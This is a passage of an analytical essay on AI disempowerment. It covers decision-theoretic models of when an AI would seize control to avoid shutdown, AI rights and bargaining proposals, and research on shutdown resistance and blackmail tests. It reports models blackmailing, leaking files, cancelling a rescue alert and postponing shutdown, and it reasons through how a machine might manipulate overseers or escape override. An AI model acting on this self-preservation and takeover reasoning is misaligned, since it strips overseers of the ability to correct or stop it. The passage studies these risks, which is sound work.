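### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may fail to correct one another, because companies can influence the voters and governments we might hope would rein them in. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway both governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with more money.

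A remedy in one area can also create the same problem in another. If the government taxes AI companies and supports everyone, people keep an income but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help only if nobody had manipulated them. *Memetic Capture* (2026) therefore traces the start of the spiral to culture, because that is where people get the values they use to govern everything else.

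These arguments show that losses can spread, but not that they will spread faster than people can repair them. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, but it took them decades, and they still depended on the people whom smoking was killing.

### Two freight companies

The pressure to hand over control is easiest to see in a single industry. Suppose two freight companies of equal size use the same AI system to set prices and plan routes. At company A, a manager approves every plan. At company B, managers approved every plan for a year, found almost nothing to correct, and stopped. B now has lower costs and can change its prices in seconds, so it grows by 10 percent a year while A grows by 5 percent. After 50 years, A is more than 11 times its original size but has only 9 percent of the two companies' combined business.

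Company A would probably not hold out that long. Its investors would move their money to Company B, or its board would drop the approvals. Yet B's owners only want profit, its customers want cheap freight, and its AI system plans routes, so none of them is trying to displace people. States face similar pressure. A government that requires an officer to approve every military response may fear losing to a neighbor whose machines respond at once, even if both governments would prefer to keep people in charge.

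This result holds only if the approvals cost more than they save. If B's unchecked system made one mistake every ten years that wiped out half its business, B would be 1.3 times its original size after the first decade, compared with 1.6 for A. A law requiring approvals at both companies would also remove B's advantage, unless customers could turn to a company in a country without such a law. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the sum of many such local, often rational decisions to delegate. Humanity has no manager who could notice their combined effect and reverse it.

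### Selection for self-serving systems

B's system only plans routes. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would also change what the systems are like. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. AI systems can meet all three conditions because developers build many versions and copy the successful ones.

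Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. A system that runs part of a power grid is also more likely to stay in use, because it is harder to switch off. Hendrycks calls such behavior selfish, meaning only that it helps a system spread at the expense of others. His example from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no hostility toward the ant it infects but makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that an AI system could put people out of work without knowing what a human is.

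Hendrycks therefore doesn't assume that machines start out with bad motives, but he expects the successful ones to end up deceiving their overseers and seeking power. This is a much stronger prediction than Kulveit and colleagues make, since their argument holds even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

*The Selfish Machine* gives a reason for doubt. It treats computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection, because people design them and they often don't mutate. People design AI systems too, and can select for honesty. But customers can select only for what they notice and care about. A company would soon drop a system that cheated it, but might keep one that made money by cheating others. Hendrycks accepts that countries and companies could prevent the whole process, though he says this would take unprecedented coordination.

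Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, had made a similar forecast in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought that businesses would automate to save money and that arms races would push armies toward ever more independent weapons. The machines might not want to take over at first, he thought, but those that changed themselves toward a "will to survive" would be harder to turn off. In a review, John Durant objected that computers express our power because we use them, not the other way round. That was true in 1997, but it is a poor answer to a forecast about what happens when people stop giving the instructions.

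### Moravec's long retirement

In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec also expected competition to push people out of factories and offices, but he thought they would enjoy it. Owners would keep collecting dividends from companies that employed nobody. Everyone else would vote for taxes on those companies and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Robots would have no vote, and their makers would design them to like serving. The companies' software would contain the law, including clauses that made law-abiding companies act together against any outlaw.

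On Earth, Moravec's machines want to please customers and obey the law. He is more pessimistic about space, where companies move their largest projects to escape high taxes. When a parent company fails, its branches in space carry on alone and redesign themselves beyond the control of human voters, and their built-in laws matter less and less. Any being that falls behind is likely to become raw material for its neighbors, and Moravec thinks this may become the usual fate of people who stay too long on Earth. The machines have their own goals by then, but they don't need a grievance against humans to displace them. His earlier book *Mind Children* described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which he did not regard as a tragedy.

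### Whether ownership and law would hold

Moravec's pensioners are comfortable because they own or tax the machines, and many critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think this is enough. One reader in LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* says he gets returns on his shares even though he has little idea what the companies are doing. If AI systems ran those companies, he would expect shareholders to keep receiving most of the surplus. On this view, the danger is that a few owners become very powerful, which is bad for everyone else but leaves humans in charge.

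Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they didn't starve, so the comparison is much better evidence for a loss of influence than for extinction. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* suggests that very powerful AI might abolish human property rights. That would require a decision, because some system would have to aim for the change and force it through.

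Both sides can point to states that live on oil and need little from their citizens. Moravec admired Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for spreading their wealth broadly within a generation. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI, claims that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That may describe Venezuela in recent years, but not the other two. Rulers who didn't need tax revenue have kept their citizens comfortable in some countries and not in others, usually without giving them much say. But even these rulers need loyal human soldiers, which a government with machine soldiers would not need.

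Another objection is that AI systems that really served people would warn them and help them act. Kulveit and colleagues themselves hope for AI delegates that argue for people's interests, but they deny that making each system obedient would be enough. In the freight example, A's managers already know why they are losing, so they don't need a warning. They need an agreement that B can't profitably break. AI systems could help negotiate one and check that everyone keeps it. Whether they would be allowed to depends on whom they serve, since B's system would presumably be working for B.

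*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would give people time to write laws and change course, though the pressure from systems already good enough to replace managers would remain.

### From lost influence to extinction

Disempowerment need not kill anyone, and *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* calls it "peaceful" if people keep their rights and live alongside AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. Delegating a task doesn't meet that standard by itself, since people can usually take the task back. B's managers could bring back the approvals next year, but in 30 years B may have nobody left who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

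In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have no need to remove us. He thinks machines do best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space to our wet planet. People already do the work such a machine would want done, building its power plants, making its chips and mining its rare earths, and they do it cheaply. But this protects people only while they remain useful, and Stock goes on to imagine a century in which people train robots to do everything humans now do.

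Stock uses that century to show how easily machines could get rid of us if they wanted to. They would wait until people relied on them for everything, then switch themselves off. The shutdown in his story is deliberate, but a technical fault or a war could cause the same blackout without anyone intending it. Subsistence farmers might survive, so even this might not cause extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people remain well off while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative losses can become absolute when people and machines compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people and AI-run businesses start with equal incomes, which then grow at the two freight companies' different rates, and both spend the same fraction on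 land. After a century, people earn about 130 times as much as they did at the start, but they can afford only about 1 percent of the land, down from half. They could have endless entertainment and still struggle to pay for food, unless machines could grow it on much less land or the law had set some land aside.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) ends its version of this path at the point where people can't afford to survive. In the past, an economy that let its workers starve would have collapsed. For people to starve while the machines' economy carried on, that economy would have to run its own mines, power stations and factories without human help, and nobody with the power to feed people could still be willing to do so. Even then, some people would probably live on land that no business wanted. They would die too only if the process made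 the whole planet unlivable, for example by heating or poisoning it.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people are unlikely to survive long once AI systems control most resources. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50 percent chance that people will gradually hand control of Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. He thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. This is a personal estimate, and for it to be right, industry would have to stop depending on people and then ruin the planet for them within about two decades.

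## Judging conflict over shutdown, and whether bargains or rights prevent it

Machines that attack pre-emptively, like HAL and Skynet, belong partly to the rebellion story and partly to the displacement story. How people treat such a machine changes what it has reason to do, even if it feels no resentment. People may be able to make peace the better choice for both sides, whether or not the machine would have a moral right to resist.

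### What a machine would pay to be safe from shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. At each step, people switch it off permanently with probability *p*. The machine can instead seize control immediately, after which nobody can switch it off. Doing so subtracts *C* from its total reward and forfeits the reward for the current step. A discount factor, γ, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.99, each reward is worth 99 percent as much as the same reward one step earlier, and an endless run of rewards is worth 100.

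A machine that cooperates can expect 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)), and one that seizes control gets γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. Seizing control is therefore better whenever *C* is below the threshold

*C\** = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))

| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | *C\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 8.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 99.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 1 | 98 |
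| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | −0.33 |

The first row and the last two are Saklakov's examples, and the others apply his formula to different risks. A patient machine facing a 1 percent risk would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe. If people cut the risk to 0.1 percent, it would give up only 8. At 0.01 percent, it would not seize control even if all it lost was the reward for the step it spent doing so. A machine that is certain people are about to switch it off, like Skynet in *Terminator 2*, would give up almost any amount of reward to prevent that.

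Saklakov also claims that a misaligned machine will want to seize control for almost any goal, citing Turner and colleagues' theorem. That theorem covers only avoiding shutdown, and his model links it to takeover by giving the machine no other way to avoid being shut down. His own examples include machines that do better by accepting the risk of shutdown than by seizing control.

He also assumes that an attempt always succeeds. If it could fail and failure meant shutdown, and if trying lowered the machine's payoff by 10, the machine in the first row would need about a 61 percent chance of success to benefit from trying.

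### The confrontation game

People can anticipate this calculation, so Saklakov models the situation as a game. Humans either trust the machine or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, while the machine either cooperates or fights. He describes most outcomes only in words such as "high" and "very low". The table below adds numbers for these, with the humans' payoff first and the machine's second.

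| | Machine cooperates | Machine fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | 10, 50 | −100, 89 |
| Humans pre-empt | 2, 0 | −20, 5 |

The 50 and the 89 come from the first row of the earlier table, with a takeover cost of 10. The humans' numbers and the machine's 5 are made up. The 5 reflects an assumption that a machine under attack gains a little by fighting back, since it might survive.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Whatever the humans do, the machine does better by fighting. The humans expect this and pre-empt, so the only equilibrium is open conflict, worth −20 and 5. Both sides would prefer trust and cooperation, worth 10 and 50, but the machine would fight if the humans trusted it.

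If people switch machines off less readily, and the risk per step falls to 0.1 percent, cooperation under trust is worth 91 to the machine instead of 50, more than the 89 it would get by fighting. Trust and cooperation then become an equilibrium. Conflict remains one too, because each side still wants to strike if it expects the other to, so two sides that both prefer peace can still fight out of fear. With these numbers, humans should trust the machine only if they think the chance of it fighting is below 1 in 11, and the machine should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of pre-emption is below 2 in 7.

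Saklakov's conclusion that conflict is the only equilibrium also depends on a machine under attack having something to gain by fighting back. If its payoff for fighting back were −5 in the original game, it would rather accept shutdown. But if it is going to accept shutdown, humans would rather trust it, and if they trust it, it would rather fight, so no pair of fixed choices would be stable.

His own remedy is alignment. If the machine's goals include a large enough penalty for harming people, *C* is always above the threshold. He adds that people must also be able to verify this, or they may strike first against a machine that would never have attacked. Checking could be very hard, since even much simpler planning problems can be too large to solve exactly.

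### Human override as a cost

Saklakov's machine pursues only a stream of rewards. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the human power to override a machine hinders it under a much wider range of goals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people will intervene, and that their intervention would halve what the machine could otherwise achieve. Their power to override it then reduces what it achieves by 5 percent on average, whether it is fetching coffee or proving theorems.

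Clark attaches three conditions:

- The machine treats its goal as settled.
- The goal doesn't itself require people to exist and do well.
- The machine doesn't expect an override to correct any mistake, either in its goal or in how it pursues it.

He admits that, given these, the claim is "nearly analytic", meaning almost true by definition. His more interesting question is what a machine would do about the disadvantage. It could accept it, make itself indispensable, influence or remove its overseers, or escape to computers that nobody else controls.

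By this accounting too, a machine that still depends on people would usually lose by killing them. If what they supply is worth 30 percent of its goal, killing them to avoid a 5 percent loss would leave it 25 points worse off, even if the attempt took no resources and was certain to succeed. The machine might do better by trying to influence its overseers. Suppose this has a 40 percent chance of recovering 3 of the 5 points and uses resources worth 0.2 points. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that people discover the attempt and intervene so severely that the machine loses 80 points instead of 5. On average, the machine would still come out about a quarter of a point ahead.

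Clark thinks this could tempt even a machine that wants people to do well. Such a goal rules out exterminating them, but doesn't obviously rule out manipulating the few people who can shut the machine down. He guesses that there are about 20,000 of them in AI companies and regulatory agencies, or 2.5 in every million people worldwide. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, ruining the lives of all 20,000 would count for only 2.5 millionths of the total, so the goal would deter the manipulation only if the machine gained less than that from it. He accepts that this doesn't hold on every theory of welfare. If people are worse off whenever someone secretly controls those who are supposed to protect them, the manipulation harms all eight billion.

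He claims only that a machine would have an incentive to escape the override, not that it would try, since it might find no way of escaping worth attempting. He also accepts that the incentive can reverse when a machine is unsure of its goal and sees people as a source of information about it. This result comes from the off-switch game, a 2017 analysis by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

For example, a machine might think its plan has a 60 percent chance of being good, worth 10 by its own standards, and a 40 percent chance of being bad, worth −10. If it goes ahead without letting people stop it, it can expect 2. If it lets people stop the plan and they always judge correctly, it can expect 6. It still prefers human control as long as people are wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But a machine that is 99 percent sure of its plan gains from human control only if people are wrong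 less than 1 percent of the time. This protection weakens as machines become more competent, or merely more confident.

Clark suspects that machines with settled goals are the more likely result of current training, but he calls this a conjecture and says the evidence is mixed. He also gave eight language models the premises of his argument, without his terminology, and asked what followed. Six reached his conclusion in most of their answers. This shows that current models can follow the reasoning, but Clark acknowledges that it doesn't show what goals any of them has.

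### Giving machines something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law makes the conflict worse. Today an AI system is the property of the company that built it, and the company has good reason to replace even a mildly misaligned one. A system that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent.

In the confrontation game, this raises the humans' payoff for shutting down a cooperative machine from 2 to, for example, 12. Humans then do better by shutting the machine down, whether it cooperates or fights. If the machine also does better by fighting, whatever the humans do, the two sides are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each has reason to attack although both would be better off if neither did. Saklakov's safeguard doesn't help here, because even a machine that would lose by starting a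 fight can expect its owner to replace it.

Threatening such a machine with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein are also doubtful about a legal right not to be shut down, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as machines become more capable, and any benefit to one side comes at the other's expense. A grand peace treaty has a similar problem, since if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side couldn't sue.

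Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give highly capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, though they are not human and don't share all our goals. People could then give a machine computing power to use for its own purposes in exchange for a cure for a disease. Courts can enforce a small bargain like this. Each one leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of billions more gives both a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the way countries that trade with each other are less likely to go to war.

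Courts would need some way to make the machine keep its side of a bargain. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest a model from maritime law, in which a court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. They think a society can give an AI system some of a person's rights and duties without the rest, so it could sign contracts and pay damages but not vote. A court could then seize the operating funds of a system that broke a contract, but only as long as the system couldn't overpower the court.

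In the first row of Saklakov's table, with a takeover cost of 10, peace would become the better choice only if trade increased the machine's reward by about 77 percent at every step. That is a large increase, although trade could also make people less eager to switch the machine off, which would lower the amount needed. But trade gives a company little reason to keep a particular machine if it can trade just as well with the replacement.

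The rights could also make machines more dangerous. A machine with money can buy computing power, hire people and pay lobbyists, all of which might reduce what it would lose in a takeover. At a 1 percent risk of shutdown, Saklakov's patient machine stays peaceful if it would lose 50 in a takeover, but not if it would lose 40. If its earnings reduced the loss by that much, the rights would have given it a reason to attack. Governments could limit what machines own, as they sometimes limit companies, but every limit also reduces what the machines gain from peace.

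A lasting shift in power causes more trouble than any single bargain, because people who expect a machine to be far stronger in five years may prefer to act now, while they can still win. The machine can't easily reassure them, since it would have to promise not to use strength it doesn't yet have. Salib and Goldstein say that their proposal is no panacea and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

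### Suspending a machine instead of deleting it

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that this confuses an off switch with a kill switch. People can stop a machine, store its complete state and start it again later. Doing so would restrict its liberty without ending its existence, much as a quarantine restricts a patient.

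The proposal covers only future systems that qualify as persons in a strong sense, for example because they can reason, keep promises and perhaps feel. Alexander and Simon don't think current language models qualify, and they don't recommend building any system that would. If such systems existed, each would have a right to continued existence and a mandatory off switch.

Machines would promise to report dangerous changes in themselves, and a trusted monitoring system without rights of its own would suspend any machine that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative the machine had chosen in advance would speak for it. The government would have to justify the suspension at regular reviews. Deletion would be possible only after a trial for a serious crime, if at all.

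Alexander and Simon argue that American law could accommodate most of this, because courts already weigh a person's liberty against public safety when they approve quarantine or commit someone to a hospital. They also note that the AI company Anthropic has promised to preserve every released model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that storage is affordable, but the promise might not reassure a machine, because its survival would depend on the company staying in business.

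A guarantee of this kind could work without appealing to the machine's sense of justice. Saklakov's model values an endless, undisturbed future at 100 and shutdown at 0, because shutdown is permanent. If shutdown were reversible, a machine facing a 1 percent risk of it per step and a takeover cost of 10 would prefer to cooperate as long as it valued being suspended at 78 or more. If restoration would give it an endless, undisturbed future, it would need to think restoration at least 78 percent likely, so a vague promise to consider the matter later would not be enough.

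Retraining is a more serious difficulty. Alexander and Simon suggest that a board might order it as a treatment, as courts sometimes order psychiatric treatment. But if people retrained a paperclip maximizer to stop caring about paperclips before restoring it, its original goal would be lost as surely as if they had deleted it. If a machine wants to protect its goal, as Bostrom expects, it would therefore have nearly as much reason to resist suspension as before. A guarantee that people would never change its goals might persuade it to accept suspension, but then they could never safely restore a machine whose goals were the problem.

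The proposal also does least for the cases that worry people most. Alexander and Simon expect systems that nobody can align to resist the off switch, but they would probably deny those systems personhood, so the guarantee would go mainly to machines that already keep their promises. It could still help with a mostly well-behaved machine that notices its goals drifting, since the machine could report this without expecting deletion. As Alexander and Simon acknowledge, the proposal depends on whether people accept the burden and the machines accept the limits on their freedom.

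### Making a deal with one system

A developer could also offer a deal to a single system without waiting for new laws. For example, it could ask the system to reveal any goals it has been hiding, and promise in return to set aside some computing power for those goals later. If the system accepted, the developer would learn about a danger it might otherwise have missed.

Suppose again that full control is worth 1 to the system and a failed takeover is worth 0. Suppose also that the system expects its developer to replace it soon, and that being replaced is worth 0 too. It should then accept any offer whose value to it, discounted by how likely it thinks the developer is to honor the offer, is greater than its chance of a successful takeover.

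| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Smallest offer if the system fully trusts the promise | Smallest offer if it thinks payment is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 0.90 | None is large enough |

The system has good reasons to doubt the developer's offer. The developer controls most of what it sees and may invent scenarios to test it, so the offer could easily be another test. Once the system has revealed its hidden goals, it has nothing left to withhold if the developer doesn't keep its side of the deal. A record of kept promises would help, as would a contract that someone other than the developer could enforce, which is one argument for the rights Salib and Goldstein propose.

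People also have to trust the system, which could reveal one harmless secret, collect the payment and hide a dangerous one. Clark mentions that a machine might solve this by binding itself through its own design and letting people verify that it has done so. He notes that this would turn the conflict into a bargaining problem in which both sides can gain. But nobody can yet inspect a large language model and confirm that it has no plan to escape human control.

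### How capable a machine can be and still bargain

A machine with very little chance of winning is easy to satisfy. People can switch it off without its agreement, but it might give them useful information in exchange for a small reward. An early offer also has to beat what the machine expects to gain by waiting. If it has a 5 percent chance of success now, but a 70 percent chance of staying undetected until its odds improve to 50 percent, waiting gives it a 35 percent chance of success. If it believes that people will replace it long before then, an offer worth 6 percent of the value of success may be enough. A working off switch therefore lets people offer less, as long as the machine expects to do better under the bargain than by fighting.

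Bargaining matters most when a machine could do great damage but might lose, and still needs people for its power and repairs. Both sides then have something to offer and something to fear. Whether a bargain can work also depends on what the machine wants. If a single data center would meet nearly all its goals, people could offer it a deal it values at 0.9 out of 1 without giving up too much. A paperclip maximizer would value a data center at almost nothing compared with the Solar System, so no offer that left people in charge could be worth as much to it as a 50% chance of taking everything.

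If a machine were certain to defeat people without losses, and no longer needed anything from them, it would have no reason to bargain. It could still honor a treaty if it valued keeping its word or gave some weight to human survival, but then its goals would protect people even without a treaty. Bargaining could protect people at that stage only if they had used an earlier bargain to shape or verify the machine's goals while they could still switch it off.

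## Reading tests and incidents as evidence of motive

Whether people need to bargain with a machine, and whether they can, depends on its goals. The only direct evidence about such goals comes from existing systems. Since 2025, language models have blackmailed a fictional executive, sabotaged a shutdown script and broken into a real company's servers. What a system does rarely reveals why it did it, so these cases don't show on their own that a robot uprising has begun.

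Most of the systems in these cases are *agents*, which here means language models that can run programs or send email as well as write text.

### Four explanations for one act

An agent that disables the script meant to switch it off may be trying to finish its task, or to protect itself whatever happens to the task. It may also be imitating a character from its training text, such as a computer that resists its makers, or reacting to how people have treated it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one condition and running the test again.

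| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a task | Let the agent finish first, or make clear that stopping matters more | It stops resisting |
| Protecting itself | Keep the threat, but make sure the task will be done without it | It still resists |
| Imitating a character | Remove the dramatic details, or train a model on different stories about AI | It resists less, or in another way |
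| Responding to mistreatment | Treat some agents well and others badly, with the same task and the same threat | The badly treated agents resist more |

A high rate of misbehavior is weak evidence of motive if two explanations both predict it. If a task-driven agent and a self-protecting one would each resist in 90 percent of runs, seeing resistance gives no reason to prefer either explanation. But suppose the agent has already finished its task, and that a task-driven agent would then resist in only 1 percent of runs, while a self-protecting one would still resist in 90 percent. A single act of resistance would then multiply the odds that the agent is self-protecting rather than task-driven by 90.

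### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known test of this kind. In its main scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company and has a goal to pursue. The emails it reads show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. Anthropic tried the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Its own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

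The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In some runs, the replacement would pursue the same goal, so only the model's own place was at stake. Some models still blackmailed the executive. In other runs, the model faced no threat of replacement, but the company's plans conflicted with its goal, and some models leaked secret documents to a competitor. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, the models behaved well.

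The runs in which the replacement shared the model's goals are the study's best evidence of self-protection. But they don't rule out imitation, because the emails still contained little besides a deadline and a guilty secret. Anthropic acknowledged that these details might work like a gun in a play, which the audience expects someone to fire.

In a scenario that Anthropic considered even more contrived, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Letting the executive die is much worse than blackmail, but it resembles what HAL did, because the death removes one person who stands in the way.

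Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that the situation was a test. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching, but the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led it to take the story seriously may also have led it to act it out.

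*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) replies to skeptics that models from every company in Anthropic's study showed blackmail or something like it, so the behavior can't be a quirk of one company's training. That is a fair point, but all these models learned from much the same human writing and were tested with the same script.

In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers repeated the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario to see whether a new way of prompting would reduce harm. The models caused little harm even without it. Every model clearly refused to pass files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were inconclusive, mostly because the model reached its length limit while still working toward a refusal. Developers may have trained the behavior away, or newer models may recognize a famous test. The researchers conclude that a real test needs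 harder, less well-known scenarios.

### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, tested 13 models in a much less dramatic setting. Thorstad (2026) describes the experiment, run by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model had to solve a series of math problems and run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

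Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had orders to finish the problems and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted in only 2 percent of runs. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the researchers said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

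Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
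| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 percent figure looks worse than it is because DeepMind counted anything except immediately running the command as a failure to comply, even if the model was only trying to save its answers. The model's reasoning also often raised the possibility that dealing with the notice was the real puzzle.

The last two rows are the most important comparisons. A model that wanted above all to survive should have resisted when threatened with being wiped, and also when shut down after the math was done. The same clear instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. But zero failures in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 cases in a million shutdowns. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance could return in a modified test, and that the models might have a mild preference for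 surviving.

Palisade's researchers had not claimed that the models wanted to survive, and they too think the models were mostly trying to finish the task. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. One reader of DeepMind's post objected that a machine which avoids shutdown in order to finish its work is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions can fix one case, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. A co-author of the study replied that the models were reasoning about a single task, which is very different from a general habit of preserving themselves.

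Both have a point. The experiments are evidence against survival being a final goal, and they show that a model can find and act on an instrumental reason to keep running. But Thorstad points out that nothing in the test would have caused serious harm, that most of the 13 models gave little cause for worry, and that this was one study of one task.

### Shutdown requests to newer models

That last objection has since weakened. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used 150 recordings of agents working on programming and other computer tasks. Each test inserted a request to stop into a recording, then gave the recording to one of seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to see what the model did next. With six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, there were 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature to find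 out whether the request came from its real operator.

The models failed to stop in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent of tests on the three collections of recordings. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on one collection. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted most in Palisade's tests, failed to stop in at most 0.4 percent of tests on any collection.

In fewer than 1 in 100 tests in each collection, a model checked the signature, found that the request was genuine and carried on anyway. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, postponed a shutdown, writing that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Models often wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, though many gave no reason. A few agreed to stop but selected the command to postpone by mistake.

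Comparing differently worded requests gives a rough check on whether models were protecting themselves. A model that feared for itself should have resisted the request to "terminate this instance immediately" more than a plain order to stop work. The termination request met the most resistance in one collection, but the plain order did in another. In all three collections, models were most likely to comply when the request said that someone had canceled the task. That fits the task explanation, since a canceled task isn't worth finishing, but the cancellation notice also didn't mention terminating the model, which weakens this evidence.

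Uncertainty about who had sent the shutdown request made a much bigger difference. In earlier runs without a signature to check, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 percent of tests from the collection on which it later always stopped. Refusing can be the right response. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files the models had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. A headline about an AI that "refused to shut down" could therefore describe a model that correctly ignored a forged message.

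### Overworked agents and patterns of emotion

None of these tests involved mistreating a model. *Does Overwork Make Agents Marxist?*, a 2026 experiment by the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen and the political economist Andrew Hall, came closer. According to the news digest Briefly, they ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the stakes, how rude the managers were, how fair the rewards were and how hard the agents had to work. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* (2026) reports that agents with grinding work began to complain about inequality and demand collective bargaining rights.

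This is the right kind of comparison for finding a grievance, and it suggests that bad treatment can change what agents write. But collective bargaining is a way to get better conditions from an employer, so the employer has to be alive. The agents also gave up nothing by complaining. People who write about grinding, badly paid work often complain about inequality, so a model that predicts human text would probably do so too.

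A stricter test would wait until the bad treatment had ended for good, then let the agents harm the rude manager if they accepted worse results for themselves. An agent that wanted better conditions would have no reason to do this, but a vengeful one would. Researchers could also tell a well-treated agent about someone else's rude manager. If it became just as hostile, the hostility would come from the story, since nobody had mistreated the agent.

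In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for something like emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, and recorded the internal pattern that went with it. They then artificially strengthened some of these patterns to see what the model would do.

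In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to rate each activity the way chess federations rate players. When they strengthened the "hostile" pattern while the model read about an activity, that activity's rating fell by 303 points on average. After a drop that size, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over some alternative would be chosen only about 15 percent of the time. The researchers report that emotion patterns also affect how often the model cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail.

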